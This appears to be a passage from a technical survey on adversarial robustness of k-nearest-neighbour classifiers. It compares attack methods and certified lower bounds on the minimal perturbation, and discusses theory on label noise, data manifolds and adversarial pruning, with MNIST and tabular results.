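For k = 1, comparing a gradient attack with the exact answer shows how far the attack is from the optimum. Sitawarin and Wagner made this comparison on MNIST images of 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each digit and 200 test images. They kept all 784 pixels, and the approximate region search considered 50 cells per image.

| k | Attack | Mean ℓ2 length | Approximate time |
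|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact region search | 2.4753 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Approximate region search | 2.4753 | 2 hours |
| 1 | 2019 gradient attack | 3.4337 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 2020 gradient attack | 2.7475 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Approximate region search | 2.9857 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 2019 gradient attack | 3.9132 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 2020 gradient attack | 2.9671 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Approximate region search | 3.2473 | 44 hours |
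| 5 | 2019 gradient attack | 3.9757 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 2020 gradient attack | 3.0913 | 5 minutes |

At k = 1, the 2019 attack overestimated the mean by 39% and the 2020 attack by 11%. Part of the 11% may arise because the gradient attack keeps pixel values within their limits, while the region search, as Yang and colleagues define it, does not.

For larger k, the gradient attack found shorter perturbations than the approximate region search, but only by 0.6% at k = 3 and 4.8% at k = 5. Sitawarin and Wagner give no error margins, so the difference at k = 3 may be due to chance. The gradient attack's speed advantage is much clearer, and it grows with k because the attack needs only a few more guide samples as k increases.

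The times do not show that gradient attacks are generally faster than exact methods. For k = 1, the exact solver of Wang, Liu and colleagues took only about three minutes for 100 images, with 30 times as many training images as the gradient attack had. The gradient attack took five minutes for 100 images, even with a graphics processor. The machines and test images differ, but for k = 1 on raw pixels there is little reason to accept an approximate answer.

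### Unknown errors for larger k

The gradient attack isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, and the comparison has no exact values for k = 3 and 5 to check it against. Finding shorter perturbations than the region search shows only that the region search was not optimal. If the gradient attack's mean were also 11% too high at k = 5, the true mean would be about 2.79, but the error measured at k = 1 may not apply to other values of k.

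Results on other datasets suggest that the error can be considerably larger. The GeoAdEx results of Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for k = 3 imply that the mean perturbation found by the gradient attack was at least a third longer than necessary on Covtype and Diabetes.

When the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation can't be computed exactly, a lower bound limits how far an attack's result can be from it. Sitawarin and Wagner obtained such a bound in 2019 for a 1-NN classifier that uses the features of a specially constructed neural network. Their attack found perturbations with a mean length of 1.82, about twice the mean certified lower bound. They attributed the gap partly to a loose bound and partly to the attack missing the shortest perturbations, but could not tell how much each contributed.

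## Proving that no smaller perturbation exists

A certificate must show that no perturbation shorter than its bound changes the predicted class, while an attack needs to find only one that does. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the simplest certificates use two distances, and stronger ones use more of the bisectors around the input. The earlier three-point example is a convenient test. The input is at (0, 0), its own class has points at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the other class has one point at (4, 0), and ε* is 1.875.

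### Half the gap between two distances

Moving the input by a length r changes its distance to any fixed point by at most r, by the triangle inequality. In the example, the nearest own-class point is 1 unit away and the nearest point of the other class is 4 units away. After the move, the first distance is at most 1 + r and the second is at least 4 − r, so the label can't change while r is below 1.5, half the gap between the original distances.

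This certificate is too conservative here because it assumes that one move can increase the first distance and reduce the second, each by the full length of the move. This is possible only if the input lies directly between the two points. Moving right from (0, 0) brings the input straight towards (4, 0), but at first increases its distance from (0, 1) only slowly.

The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, provided the same distance measures the attacker's change. It gives a quick certificate even for ℓ1, where finding ε* is NP-complete. If the example uses ℓ1 throughout, the bound is again 1.5, which is exact because (1.5, 0) is 2.5 units from all three training points.

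For a larger odd k, let s = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes that guarantees a majority. The certificate is half the gap between the distance to the s-th nearest point of the other classes and the distance to the s-th nearest own-class point. Under any perturbation shorter than this, at least s own-class points remain closer than all but s − 1 points of the other classes, so the original label keeps its majority. In the earlier one-dimensional example with k = 3, these distances are 9 and 1, which gives a lower bound of 4, compared with the true ε* of 5.

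All of this assumes that the training points stay fixed. If they can move too, both ends of each distance can change. Sumiya (2026), in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures*, proves that a point keeps the same k nearest neighbours if all points move by less than a quarter of the gap between its k-th and (k + 1)-th nearest distances. A three-point example on a line shows that no larger fraction is always safe. Other certificates cover training sets with missing or incorrect values, but they do not cover changes to the input.

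### The distance to one bisector

To make xⱼ the nearest neighbour, an attacker has to move the input across the bisector between xⱼ and every own-class point xᵢ. If the input starts on the own-class side, its distance to that bisector is

Cᵢⱼ = (‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖),

and if it starts on the other side, Cᵢⱼ is zero. The perturbation must be at least as long as the largest of these distances for the chosen xⱼ. The attacker can choose any point of another class, so the certificate is the smallest result over all of them:

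ε* ≥ minⱼ maxᵢ Cᵢⱼ.

Wang, Liu and colleagues derived this formula from the dual of their quadratic program. Any nonnegative multipliers give a lower bound, so they set all of them except λᵢ to zero. The dual objective is then −½λᵢ²‖aᵢ‖² − λᵢbᵢ, which is largest at λᵢ = −bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖² if bᵢ is negative. The maximum is bᵢ²/(2‖aᵢ‖²), which equals Cᵢⱼ²/2, so Cᵢⱼ is a lower bound on the perturbation's length.

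In the example, both own-class points give (16 − 1)/(2√17), so the certificate is 1.819. The certificate is always at least half the gap. The numerator of Cᵢⱼ is the difference between the two distances multiplied by their sum, and ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ can't exceed that sum, so Cᵢⱼ is at least half the difference.

The earlier 1-NN comparison used this certificate, which came within 8% of the exact mean but took more than half as long to compute as the exact answer. With k = 1, a tester who has time to compute the certificate can usually compute the exact answer instead.

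The saving is limited because a certificate must cover every point of the other classes. An attack still gives a valid upper bound if some of these points are skipped, but a certificate may be wrong, because a skipped point could be the one that allows the shortest perturbation. Own-class points can be left out safely, since omitting them can only lower the maximum taken over them, which leaves a valid lower bound.

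### Using several bisectors together

The single-bisector bound is less than ε* when the shortest perturbation ends where several bisectors meet. Making more of the multipliers positive can close the gap. In the example, the greedy solver's first step produces the bound of 1.819 from the bisector with (0, 1). Its second step gives the other own-class point a small multiplier and raises the bound to 1.832. With further steps, the bound approaches 1.875.

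A solver's dual value is a valid lower bound at every step, even though stopping early may return a perturbation that doesn't change the label. With many points of other classes, the overall certificate is the smallest of their bounds, so extra solver steps are useful only for the points with the lowest bounds.

### Extending the bound to more neighbours

For k > 1, Wang, Liu and colleagues use the same distances Cᵢⱼ but take different ranks. The label can change only if the k nearest neighbours include at least s points from other classes and at most s − 1 own-class points.

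For any one of those s points, xⱼ, the perturbed input can still be closer to as many as s − 1 own-class points than to xⱼ, but it has to cross the bisectors between xⱼ and all the other own-class points. Even if the bisectors it avoids are the farthest away, the perturbation must be at least as long as Dⱼ, the s-th largest Cᵢⱼ for that xⱼ.

The perturbation has to be at least as long as Dⱼ for each of the s points. This bound is lowest for the s points with the smallest Dⱼ, where it equals the s-th smallest Dⱼ. The certificate is therefore the s-th smallest value over j of the s-th largest value of Cᵢⱼ over i. With k = 1, both ranks are 1 and the formula is the same as before.

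In the one-dimensional example with k = 3 and the input at 1, the second-largest bisector distance for each point of class B is as follows:

| Point of class B | Distances to its bisectors with 0, 2 and 3 | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6, 5, 4.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 3.5, 4.5, 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4, 5, 5.5 | 5 |
| 11 | 4.5, 5.5, 6 | 5.5 |

The second-smallest number in the last column is 5, which equals ε*.

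The formula also works with more than two labels if all the other classes are treated as one. If the original class has s votes, it has a majority however the remaining votes are split, so it can lose only when at least s neighbours come from other classes. The certificate may be looser in this case, because those neighbours may have different labels and leave the original label in the lead.

### The widening gap on MNIST

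Wang, Liu and colleagues also computed the certificate in their test of the greedy attack on the digits 8 and 0.

| k | Certificate, mean ℓ2 | Greedy attack, mean ℓ2 | Attack divided by certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 1.73 |

They describe the bounds as tight, which is fair for k = 1 but hard to accept for k = 9. Between k = 1 and k = 9, the attack's upper bound on the mean minimum perturbation rises by 52%, while the certified lower bound falls by 4%. The true mean could therefore have risen by as much as 67% or fallen by as much as 12%.

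The certificate hardly changes because its two ranks have opposite effects. At k = 9, it uses the fifth-largest distance over the own-class images instead of the largest, which lowers the bound, and the fifth-smallest result over the other digit's images instead of the smallest, which raises it. Each digit has almost 6,000 training images, so moving four places in either ranking makes little difference.

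More importantly, the formula doesn't account for the need to approach several training points at once. Suppose an input at the origin has five own-class points at, or arbitrarily close to, the same position. The other class has five points, each 4 units away along a different axis. To win s votes, an attacker must move the input 2 units along each of s axes, so ε* is 2√s. Every bisector is 2 units away, so the certificate is 2 for every k. At k = 9, ε* is 4.47, more than twice the certificate.

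In that example, the certificate accounts for the entire gap, because the greedy attack finds the shortest perturbation. On MNIST, the greedy attack probably accounts for some of the gap, since a gradient attack did better in every comparison that Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues made on other datasets. We can't tell how much without exact distances for k > 1.

### A lower bound from an unfinished search

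GeoAdEx crosses facets in order of their distance from the input, so if its exact version stops early, the distance it has reached is a lower bound on ε*. In the one-dimensional example, this bound rises from 3.5 to 4.5 and then to 5, where it meets the upper bound.

Wang, Liu and colleagues published both an upper and a lower bound in 2019, including for k > 1, so Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues are wrong to claim that no earlier approach provided both. Their method, GeoAdEx, did add a lower bound that improves with more computing time until it reaches ε*. The earlier certificate for k > 1 is a loose bound from a single calculation, and more computing time doesn't tighten it.

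This advantage is mostly theoretical for k > 1, because the faster version of GeoAdEx used in those experiments lacks the guarantee. The formula based on bisector distances keeps its guarantee, and its running time does not depend on k.

### Checking a whole region with abstract interpretation

A tester may only need to know whether the label can change within a given radius r. *Abstract interpretation*, a technique from software verification, checks this by calculating with sets of values instead of single values. The sets may be larger than necessary but never omit a possible value, so if only one label remains possible at the end, that label is certified for the whole region.

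The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose each coordinate of the input in the three-point example can change by up to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit), so both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The squared distance to either own-class point is at most 1² + 2² = 5, and the squared distance to (4, 0) is at least 3² = 9. The own-class points are therefore always closer, so the label can't change.

For k > 1, the method counts the votes each label could receive. In the one-dimensional example with k = 3, suppose the input can move by up to 3.2. The points at 0 and 2 are then at most 4.2 units away, while every point of class B is at least 4.8 units away. Class A therefore receives at least two votes, and the third neighbour could be the point at 3 or the one at 9.

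Interval bounds become less precise as the region grows. In the three-point example under the ℓ∞ norm, the interval method certifies any radius up to 1.325, the single-bisector formula gives 1.5, and the true distance is 1.875. The interval method loses precision because it takes the worst case for each training point separately. The input is farthest from (0, 1) when its second coordinate is as low as possible, but closest to (4, 0) when that coordinate is zero, so no single input attains both worst cases.

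Interval bounds on distances can fail to certify a robust label even in one dimension. Suppose the input is at 0 and can move by up to 2, with an own-class point at 3 and another class's point at 5. The input's distance ranges from 1 to 5 for the own-class point and from 3 to 7 for the other. These ranges overlap, so the intervals can't certify the label, even though the own-class point is always exactly 2 units closer.

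*Zonotopes* are sets that record how values depend on shared sources of variation. If u is the input's position, the two distances on the line are 3 − u and 5 − u. A zonotope uses the same symbol for u in both, so u cancels when the method compares them. Zonotopes are exact for sums but must approximate squares. This adds a separate error to each Euclidean distance, so they sometimes fail to certify an input that intervals can certify.

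Both kinds of set are precise enough to certify more than 90% of test inputs on several standard datasets, with k from 1 to 7, when each feature can change by up to 2%. An uncertified input may still be robust, so the share of uncertified inputs is only an upper limit on the share that an attacker could exploit.

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents a method that certifies an input if and only if its label can't change within the perturbation region. The method divides the region into hypercubes and builds a graph of which training points can come before others in order of distance. The authors report that it certifies significantly more inputs than earlier methods and scales to widely used datasets.

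A tester can also use an exact yes-or-no method to find ε* to any desired precision, by repeating it at different radii to narrow down where the answer changes. The hardness results for larger k make it unlikely that any exact method is fast on every dataset, but they concern changes measured in ℓ2, so they don't directly show how hard the problem is for hypercubes, which correspond to ℓ∞.

### Classifiers with a few learned prototypes

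Some classifiers replace the training set with a small number of learned points called *prototypes* and give each input the label of the nearest one. This is 1-NN with prototypes in place of training points, so all of the certificates above still apply.

The exact calculation also requires much less computation. With ten classes and ten prototypes per class, there are 90 quadratic programs with 10 constraints each, compared with about 54,000 much larger ones for the full MNIST training set before screening.

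A training procedure can also move the prototypes to enlarge the certificate, because the half-gap and single-bisector bounds change smoothly with the prototypes' positions. The exceptions are positions where a different prototype becomes the nearest or a different bisector sets the bound. Ordinary 1-NN does not allow this kind of training unless the training set itself changes. Using too few prototypes may reduce accuracy.

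### Learned distances

A classifier can also learn how much weight each feature should have when it ranks neighbours. A *Mahalanobis distance* does this with a fixed matrix M, and the squared distance between u and v is (u − v)ᵀM(u − v). The bisectors remain flat, because the terms that are quadratic in the input cancel just as they do for Euclidean distance. If d is the Mahalanobis distance and the attacker's change is still measured in ℓ2, the distance to a bisector is

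(d(z, xⱼ)² − d(z, xᵢ)²) / (2‖M(xⱼ − xᵢ)‖).

The same minimum, maximum and ranks then give certificates for k = 1 and for larger k.

In the three-point example, the first coordinate separates the classes and the second only adds distance between points of the same class. Reducing the second coordinate's weight to a quarter raises ε* from 1.875 to 1.969 and the single-bisector bound from 1.819 to 1.965. Increasing it to four lowers them to 1.5 and 1.061. The choice of metric therefore affects both the classifier's robustness and how much of that robustness the single-bisector bound can prove.

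Certification becomes harder if the metric depends on the input. In *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, Touza (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to learn a matrix that varies by region. The quadratic terms no longer cancel, so the bisectors can be curved. Touza's certificate is again based on the gap between two distances. Touza proves that a perturbation δ changes every learned distance by at most κ‖δ‖, so a 1-NN label can't change while ‖δ‖ is less than the gap divided by 2κ.

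One part of the constant κ covers how far the input moves under a fixed matrix, and the other covers how quickly the matrix changes as the input moves. For the parameter limits in Touza's experiments, the second part alone is at least 1,200. The guaranteed radius is then less than 1/2,400 of the gap, which is too small to be very useful. A bound based on the learned matrices, instead of the most extreme ones allowed, could be considerably better.

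For k > 1, Touza's certificate uses the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th nearest distances. This guarantees that the set of neighbours stays the same, which is more than is needed to preserve the label. In the one-dimensional example with ordinary distances, it would give a bound of 3, compared with 4 for the version that only preserves the majority.

Touza's training objective includes a term that rewards larger gaps relative to the distances, but the resulting classifiers lost more accuracy under strong random noise than ordinary Euclidean k-NN did. The average drop across 13 datasets was 5.8 percentage points, against 3.8 for Euclidean k-NN. Touza attributes this mainly to the choice of k, which was usually 1 with the learned metrics but had a median of 6 for the Euclidean classifiers. The robustness term may still have helped slightly, since removing it lowered accuracy under noise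 from 81.7% to 81.2% in a smaller test. Random noise rarely pushes an input in the worst direction, so these results are weak evidence about the minimal adversarial distance.

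## When nearest neighbours on raw inputs are robust, and how removing training points helps

Attacks and certificates measure ε* for an existing classifier. How large ε* can be depends mainly on how certain the labels are and how far apart the classes lie compared with the gaps between training points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri describe label certainty with a function η(x), the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. The label at x is certain if η(x) is 0 or 1. If η(x) is 0.9, one in ten examples at x has label 0, either because of recording errors or because the classes overlap there.

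### Noisy labels and a fixed k

Where η lies strictly between 0 and 1, more training data makes k-NN less robust. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that for any fixed k, ε* at such an input tends to zero as the training set grows. The theorem assumes that η is continuous near the input and that the inputs have a probability density.

The proof starts with a ball of any small radius around the input, containing many smaller balls that don't overlap. Once the training set is large enough, each small ball contains at least k training points, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it. Different centres then have different neighbours, with independent labels. At each centre, there is some chance that all k neighbours belong to class 1 and some chance that all belong to class 0. With enough small balls, both almost certainly happen somewhere. Whatever label the input has, an attacker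 can therefore change it without leaving the original ball.

Suppose η is 0.9 and k is 3. The chance that all three neighbours of a centre belong to the less common class is 0.001, so with about 3,000 small balls there is a 95% chance that this happens at least once. With k = 5, it takes about 300,000 balls, so a larger fixed k only delays the loss of robustness.

Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this. If η is 0.9 everywhere, the best possible classifier is right 90% of the time. The accuracy of 1-NN approaches 82%, but its robust error approaches 100% at every radius above zero.

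### Letting k grow with the training set

The natural remedy is to increase k as the training set grows. The benchmark is the *Bayes-optimal* rule, which gives every input its more probable label and so has the lowest possible ordinary error. At a given input, this rule's ε* is at least r if η stays on the same side of 1/2 everywhere within distance r of that input.

The accuracy of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes-optimal rule if k grows without limit, however slowly, while k/n shrinks to zero. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove the same for its robustness, but only when k is at least of order √(dn log n). Their proof needs a larger k because robustness requires the vote to be right at every point within r of the input, not just at the input itself, since an attacker can search for a point where chance has produced a wrong majority. With k this large, the share of votes is very likely to be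 close to its expected value in every ball of k training points at once, so the k-NN classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal rule except near places where η crosses 1/2.

For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, √(dn log n) is about 22,700. The theorem multiplies this by a constant and divides it by a margin that must shrink towards zero, so the required k could be much larger. Even 22,700 neighbours would be 38% of the training set. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so more than two thirds of the votes would come from other digits. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call a k of this order too high to use in practice.

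They leave open whether k has to grow so fast, and a counting argument suggests it doesn't. Balls in d dimensions can pick out at most about n^(d+1) different groups from n training points. If η is at least 1/2 + Δ at all k members of a group, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2kΔ²). The sum of these chances over all groups is small once k exceeds a constant multiple of d log n/Δ². With a million training points in two dimensions and Δ = 0.25, about 370 neighbours are enough for 99% confidence, whereas √(dn log n) is about 5,300. The argument doesn't help with MNIST, where the same Δ would require more neighbours than there are training images.

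### Classes on separate surfaces

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study data with no label noise. In their model, each class lies on its own surface inside the input space, usually with far fewer dimensions than the space. For example, all images of one handwritten 4 as it rotates form a one-dimensional curve in a space of 784 dimensions.

Let D be the smallest distance between the surfaces of two classes. Even a perfect classifier can't guarantee an ε* above D/2 for every input, because the two closest points of different classes are only D apart. For a radius r below D/2, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a sufficient condition for 1-NN: every point on a surface must have a training point within c, where

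c ≤ D − 2r.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. After a perturbation of length r, the input is within r + c of a training point of its own class and at least D − r from every training point of another class. It keeps its label if r + c is no larger than D − r, which is the condition above. With surfaces 2 units apart, a radius of 0.5 requires a training point within 1 unit of every surface point, and a radius of 0.9 requires one within 0.2 units.

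These figures are often too cautious, because the Voronoi cells of densely sampled surfaces stretch away from the surface. Nearby training points of the same class limit how far a cell extends along the surface. Moving away from a flat surface at a right angle adds the same amount to the squared distance to each of these points, so the nearest of them stays the nearest. The nearest neighbour changes only when a point on another surface becomes closer. For two flat, parallel surfaces 2 units apart, the condition relaxes to c ≤ 2√(1 − r), which allows c up to 1.41 for r = 0.5 and 0.63 for r = 0.9.

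### The cost of dense sampling

The number of training points needed to satisfy the condition grows exponentially with m, the dimension of the surface. To put every point of an m-dimensional cube within c of a regular grid, the grid can have a spacing of at most 2c/√m. For a cube with sides of 20 units and c = 1, that means:

| Dimension of the surface | Approximate training points per class |
|---|---|
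| 2 | 200 |
| 5 | 5.6 million |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ |

A more efficient arrangement would use fewer points, but the growth would still be exponential. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so a two-dimensional surface needs the same number of training points in 784 dimensions as in three.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this result to criticise adversarial training that perturbs each training point only within a ball of fixed size. In high dimensions, such balls cover almost none of the region near the surface. For the two parallel flat surfaces, a method that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many training points as 1-NN, or 32 times as many for m = 10. The theorem describes only what the training guarantees, and a real network may well generalise beyond the balls.

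Their experiment with two parallel squares is less informative than it looks. With 450 training points, 1-NN withstood every perturbation in the test, while an adversarially trained network was less robust even with 6,498 points. But the training points seem to form the same grid in both squares, with each point directly opposite another, so the 1-NN boundary is exactly halfway between the squares however coarse the grid is.

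Khoury and Hadfield-Menell created adversarial examples on MNIST for an adversarially trained network. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, 1-NN labelled 78% of them correctly, while the network got none right. This is weak evidence about the ε* of 1-NN, because the attack targeted the network. Wang, Liu and colleagues had already calculated the robust error of 1-NN on MNIST exactly, and it was 27% at a radius of only 0.1.

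When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked nearest neighbours directly, the classifier made mistakes, but the altered images began to look like the digits it mistook them for. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri noticed the same with 1s and 7s. After an effective attack of ℓ2 length 3, even people could find the digit ambiguous. Past that point, it is unclear whether a classifier should keep the original label.

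### Why the two theories are compatible

One theory predicts that 1-NN loses all its robustness as data accumulates if labels are uncertain, and the other that it becomes as robust as the distance between the classes allows if labels are certain. These results don't conflict, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe theirs as complementary. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also prove that k-NN with a fixed k is robust at inputs where the label is certain throughout the surrounding region.

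A small amount of noise can move a problem from one case to the other. Suppose two classes lie on parallel lines 2 units apart, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With 10 training points per unit of length, wrong labels are on average 10 units apart on each line, so most inputs have an ε* close to 1. With 1,000 points per unit, the nearest wrongly labelled point is on average 0.05 from an input, and the input's ε* is no larger than that distance. Adding data helps at first because it fills the gaps between training points, but later hurts because it places wrong labels near every input.

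A larger k delays the second effect. With k = 3, the predicted label changes only where at least two of three consecutive training points have wrong labels. At 1,000 points per unit, this happens about once every 5 units.

### Intrinsic dimension

The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data varies around a typical point. For data on a surface, it is the dimension of the surface. According to Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's summary, *The vulnerability of learning to adversarial perturbation increases with intrinsic dimensionality* (Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for creating adversarial examples for nearest neighbours and shows that attacks become more effective as intrinsic dimension increases.

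Part of the reason is that an input's distances to different training points become more similar as the data varies in more directions. If data varies in m directions, the number of training points within a distance t of an input grows roughly as tᵐ. The 100th-nearest training point is therefore about 100^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest, which is a factor of 10 for m = 2 but only 1.10 for m = 50. Suppose the nearest point is 1 unit away and belongs to the input's class, and the 100th is the closest from another class. The simplest certificate for 1-NN is half the gap between those distances, which is 4.5 for m = 2 and 0.05 for m = 50. The true ε* may be larger.

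### A 1-NN classifier that discards doubtful points

A huge k and an exponentially large training set are both impractical, but we can edit the training set. If all training points with different labels are at least 2r apart, 1-NN is robust near those points. An input at distance τ from its nearest training point is at least 2r − τ from every point of another class, so its ε* is at least r − τ by the half-gap certificate.

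In 2018, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri published a method of this kind that first identifies training points it must keep. They chose this over keeping the largest set of training points in which different labels are more than r apart, which they considered unstable even with a lot of data. The method examines the nearest 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ² neighbours of each training point, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the share of class 1 among those neighbours is above 1/2 + Δ or below 1/2 − Δ, the majority label becomes the point's confident label.

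The method always keeps a training point if its label matches its confident label and every training point within r has the same confident label. It then keeps as many of the remaining points as the separation allows. New inputs get the label of the nearest point in the edited set, so the classifier is still 1-NN. The experiments used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1. With 2,000 training points, the method therefore checks 157 neighbours and assigns a confident label only if more than 95% of them agree.

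The accompanying theorem overstates the guarantee. Its lower bound on ε* is r − 2τ for inputs within τ of a training point that must be kept, but a separation of r guarantees only r/2 − τ. Suppose there are two training points, one of each class, slightly more than r apart. The label changes halfway between them, so an input at either point has τ = 0 and an ε* of about r/2, half the theorem's bound.

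Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested the method with two white-box attacks (a straight-line attack and an attack on a smoothed substitute) and two black-box attacks. Against the white-box attacks, the method was more accurate than ordinary 1-NN at every attack radius on Halfmoon (two features, 2,000 training points) and Abalone (seven features, 500 training points). On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate at small radii and more accurate at large ones. None of the attacks is exact, so the true robustness may be lower than measured.

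### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues simplified the idea in the 2020 paper that presented their region-based attack. Their method, *adversarial pruning*, removes the fewest training points needed to leave points with different labels at least 2r apart. Any classifier can then use the remaining points.

Choosing the points to remove is a graph problem. Each training point is a node, and an edge connects two points that have different labels and are no more than 2r apart. The task is to delete as few nodes as possible so that no edges remain, which is the minimum vertex cover problem.

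With two classes, every edge runs from one class to the other, which makes the problem easy. A *matching* is a set of edges that share no nodes. At least one end of each edge in a matching must be deleted, so the size of any matching is a lower bound on the number of deletions. In a two-class graph, the size of the largest matching equals the minimum number of deletions. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds this matching in time proportional to the number of edges times √n, and the points to delete can be computed from it.

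With three or more classes, finding the smallest set of points to delete is NP-hard. A simple approximation repeatedly picks a remaining edge and deletes both ends. It never deletes more than twice the minimum, because any solution must delete at least one end of each picked edge. The extra deletions may reduce accuracy, but remaining points with different labels are still at least 2r apart.

In one dimension, suppose class A has training points at 0, 1, 2 and 4.5, class B has points at 4, 5 and 6, and r is 0.75. The A point at 4.5 is within 2r = 1.5 of all three B points, and no other pair from opposite classes is that close, so pruning deletes only that point. For an input at 5.2, the nearest decision boundary then moves from 4.75 to 3, and ε* rises from 0.45 to 2.2. The approximation might also delete the point at 4, which would put the boundary at 3.5 and reduce ε* to 1.7.

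### What pruning tries to approximate

The classifier with the best ordinary accuracy may not have the lowest robust error. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and belong to class A, except for a strip from 4.9 to 5.1 that belongs to class B. The Bayes-optimal rule labels every input correctly, but at r = 0.5 an attacker can change its prediction for any input between 4.4 and 5.6, so its robust error is 12%. A classifier that answers A everywhere is wrong only on the strip, even under attack, so its robust error is 2%.

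Yang and colleagues call the classifier with the lowest robust error at radius r the *r-optimal* classifier. For any classifier, two inputs with different labels, each with an ε* of at least r, must be at least 2r apart, since otherwise some point on the line between them would need both labels. Finding the r-optimal classifier therefore means choosing one region per class, with the regions at least 2r apart, so that they contain as many correctly labelled examples as possible. Pruning solves the same problem using the training points instead of the true distribution.

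In the strip example, pruning would delete the B points, about 2% of the training set. To keep them, it would have to delete all A points within 1 unit of the strip, about 20% of the set. Pruning would therefore remove the B points as if they were noise, even though their labels are correct, and if class B were a rare disease, the training set would lose every example of it.

### Gains and losses on real data

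Yang and colleagues pruned the nine datasets on which they had tested their attack, using r = 0.3, and again measured ε* exactly for 1-NN in ℓ∞. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1. The table shows seven of the datasets, with accuracies measured on 200 test inputs.

| Dataset | Training points kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean ε* before | Mean ε* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
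| Australian | 93% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 0.151 | 0.249 |
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.137 | 0.193 |
| Covtype | 71% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 61% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 5 | 87% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 0.075 | 0.089 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.090 | 0.278 |

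The mean distance rose on all seven datasets, by between 19% and 370%. On Australian and Cancer, it rose by 65% and 41% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Accuracy on Fourclass fell by a quarter because 1-NN had already been perfect on it, so pruning removed useful points. On Halfmoon and MNIST 1s and 7s, the distance rose by 178% and 39%.

The largest increases are partly misleading. On Diabetes, the accuracy after pruning is close to the roughly 65% that a classifier would get by always choosing the more common class. Raising r to 0.5 on Diabetes and Covtype removed almost no more points, which suggests that little was left of the less common class. Much of the gain on these two datasets may come from giving almost every input the same label. On Fashion-MNIST classes 0 and 6, pruning with r = 0.5 kept exactly half of the images, and accuracy fell to 49.5%.

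The mean ε* after pruning is below 0.3 on every dataset in the table. One reason is that test inputs don't coincide with training points, which reduces the guarantee from r to r − τ. Another is that Yang and colleagues measured the separation in ℓ∞, while the classifier ranks neighbours by Euclidean distance. Suppose two training points differ by 0.6 in one feature and by 0.1 in 24 others. They are 0.6 apart in ℓ∞, so pruning with r = 0.3 can keep both. But an ℓ∞ perturbation of only 0.1 can move an input from one of these points to the Euclidean bisector between them.

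In the same experiments, pruning matched the 2018 method on four datasets and did better on the other five. With k = 3, pruning increased the mean distance found by the approximate attack on all nine, by factors of 1.13 to 3.31. Adversarial training, which for nearest neighbours means adding perturbed copies of the training points with their original labels, made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine. Such copies can lie close to points of the other class, the situation that pruning is meant to remove.

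Pruning also has theoretical support for large training sets. A classifier has *robust consistency* if its robust error approaches the lowest achievable value as the training set grows. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, credit Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) with showing that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers can be robustly consistent when combined with adversarial pruning. Kernel classifiers weight votes by distance, as the soft version of 1-NN does. Consistency alone doesn't establish how much data is enough.

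### How fast robust error can fall

Zhang and colleagues address the question of speed for two-class problems. Their measure is the *adversarial excess risk*, the robust error of a classifier at radius r minus the ordinary error of the Bayes-optimal rule. They compare it with two simpler quantities:

- E is the classifier's ordinary excess risk, meaning its ordinary error minus that of the Bayes-optimal rule.
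- B is the probability that an input has a point within r to which the classifier gives a different label.

They prove that the adversarial excess risk is at most E + B and at least half of that sum. If no point within r of an input has a different predicted label, an attacker can't change the prediction, so the input contributes only to E. If there is such a point, the attacker can produce an error whichever label is correct. In the strip example, the Bayes-optimal rule has E = 0 and B = 12%, while the classifier that always answers A has E = 2% and B = 0.

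This split applies to every classifier, including k-NN, and explains why robust classifiers need more smoothing. Suppose η has smoothness β ≤ 1 and dips below 1/2 in a strip of width h. Over that width, η can change by at most about h^β. Ignoring the strip adds about h^β × h = h^(β+1) to E, while following the dip adds about r to B, because inputs near the edges of the strip become vulnerable. Following the dip is worthwhile only if h^(β+1) is larger than r, so a robust classifier should smooth away any dip narrower than about r^(1/(β+1)).

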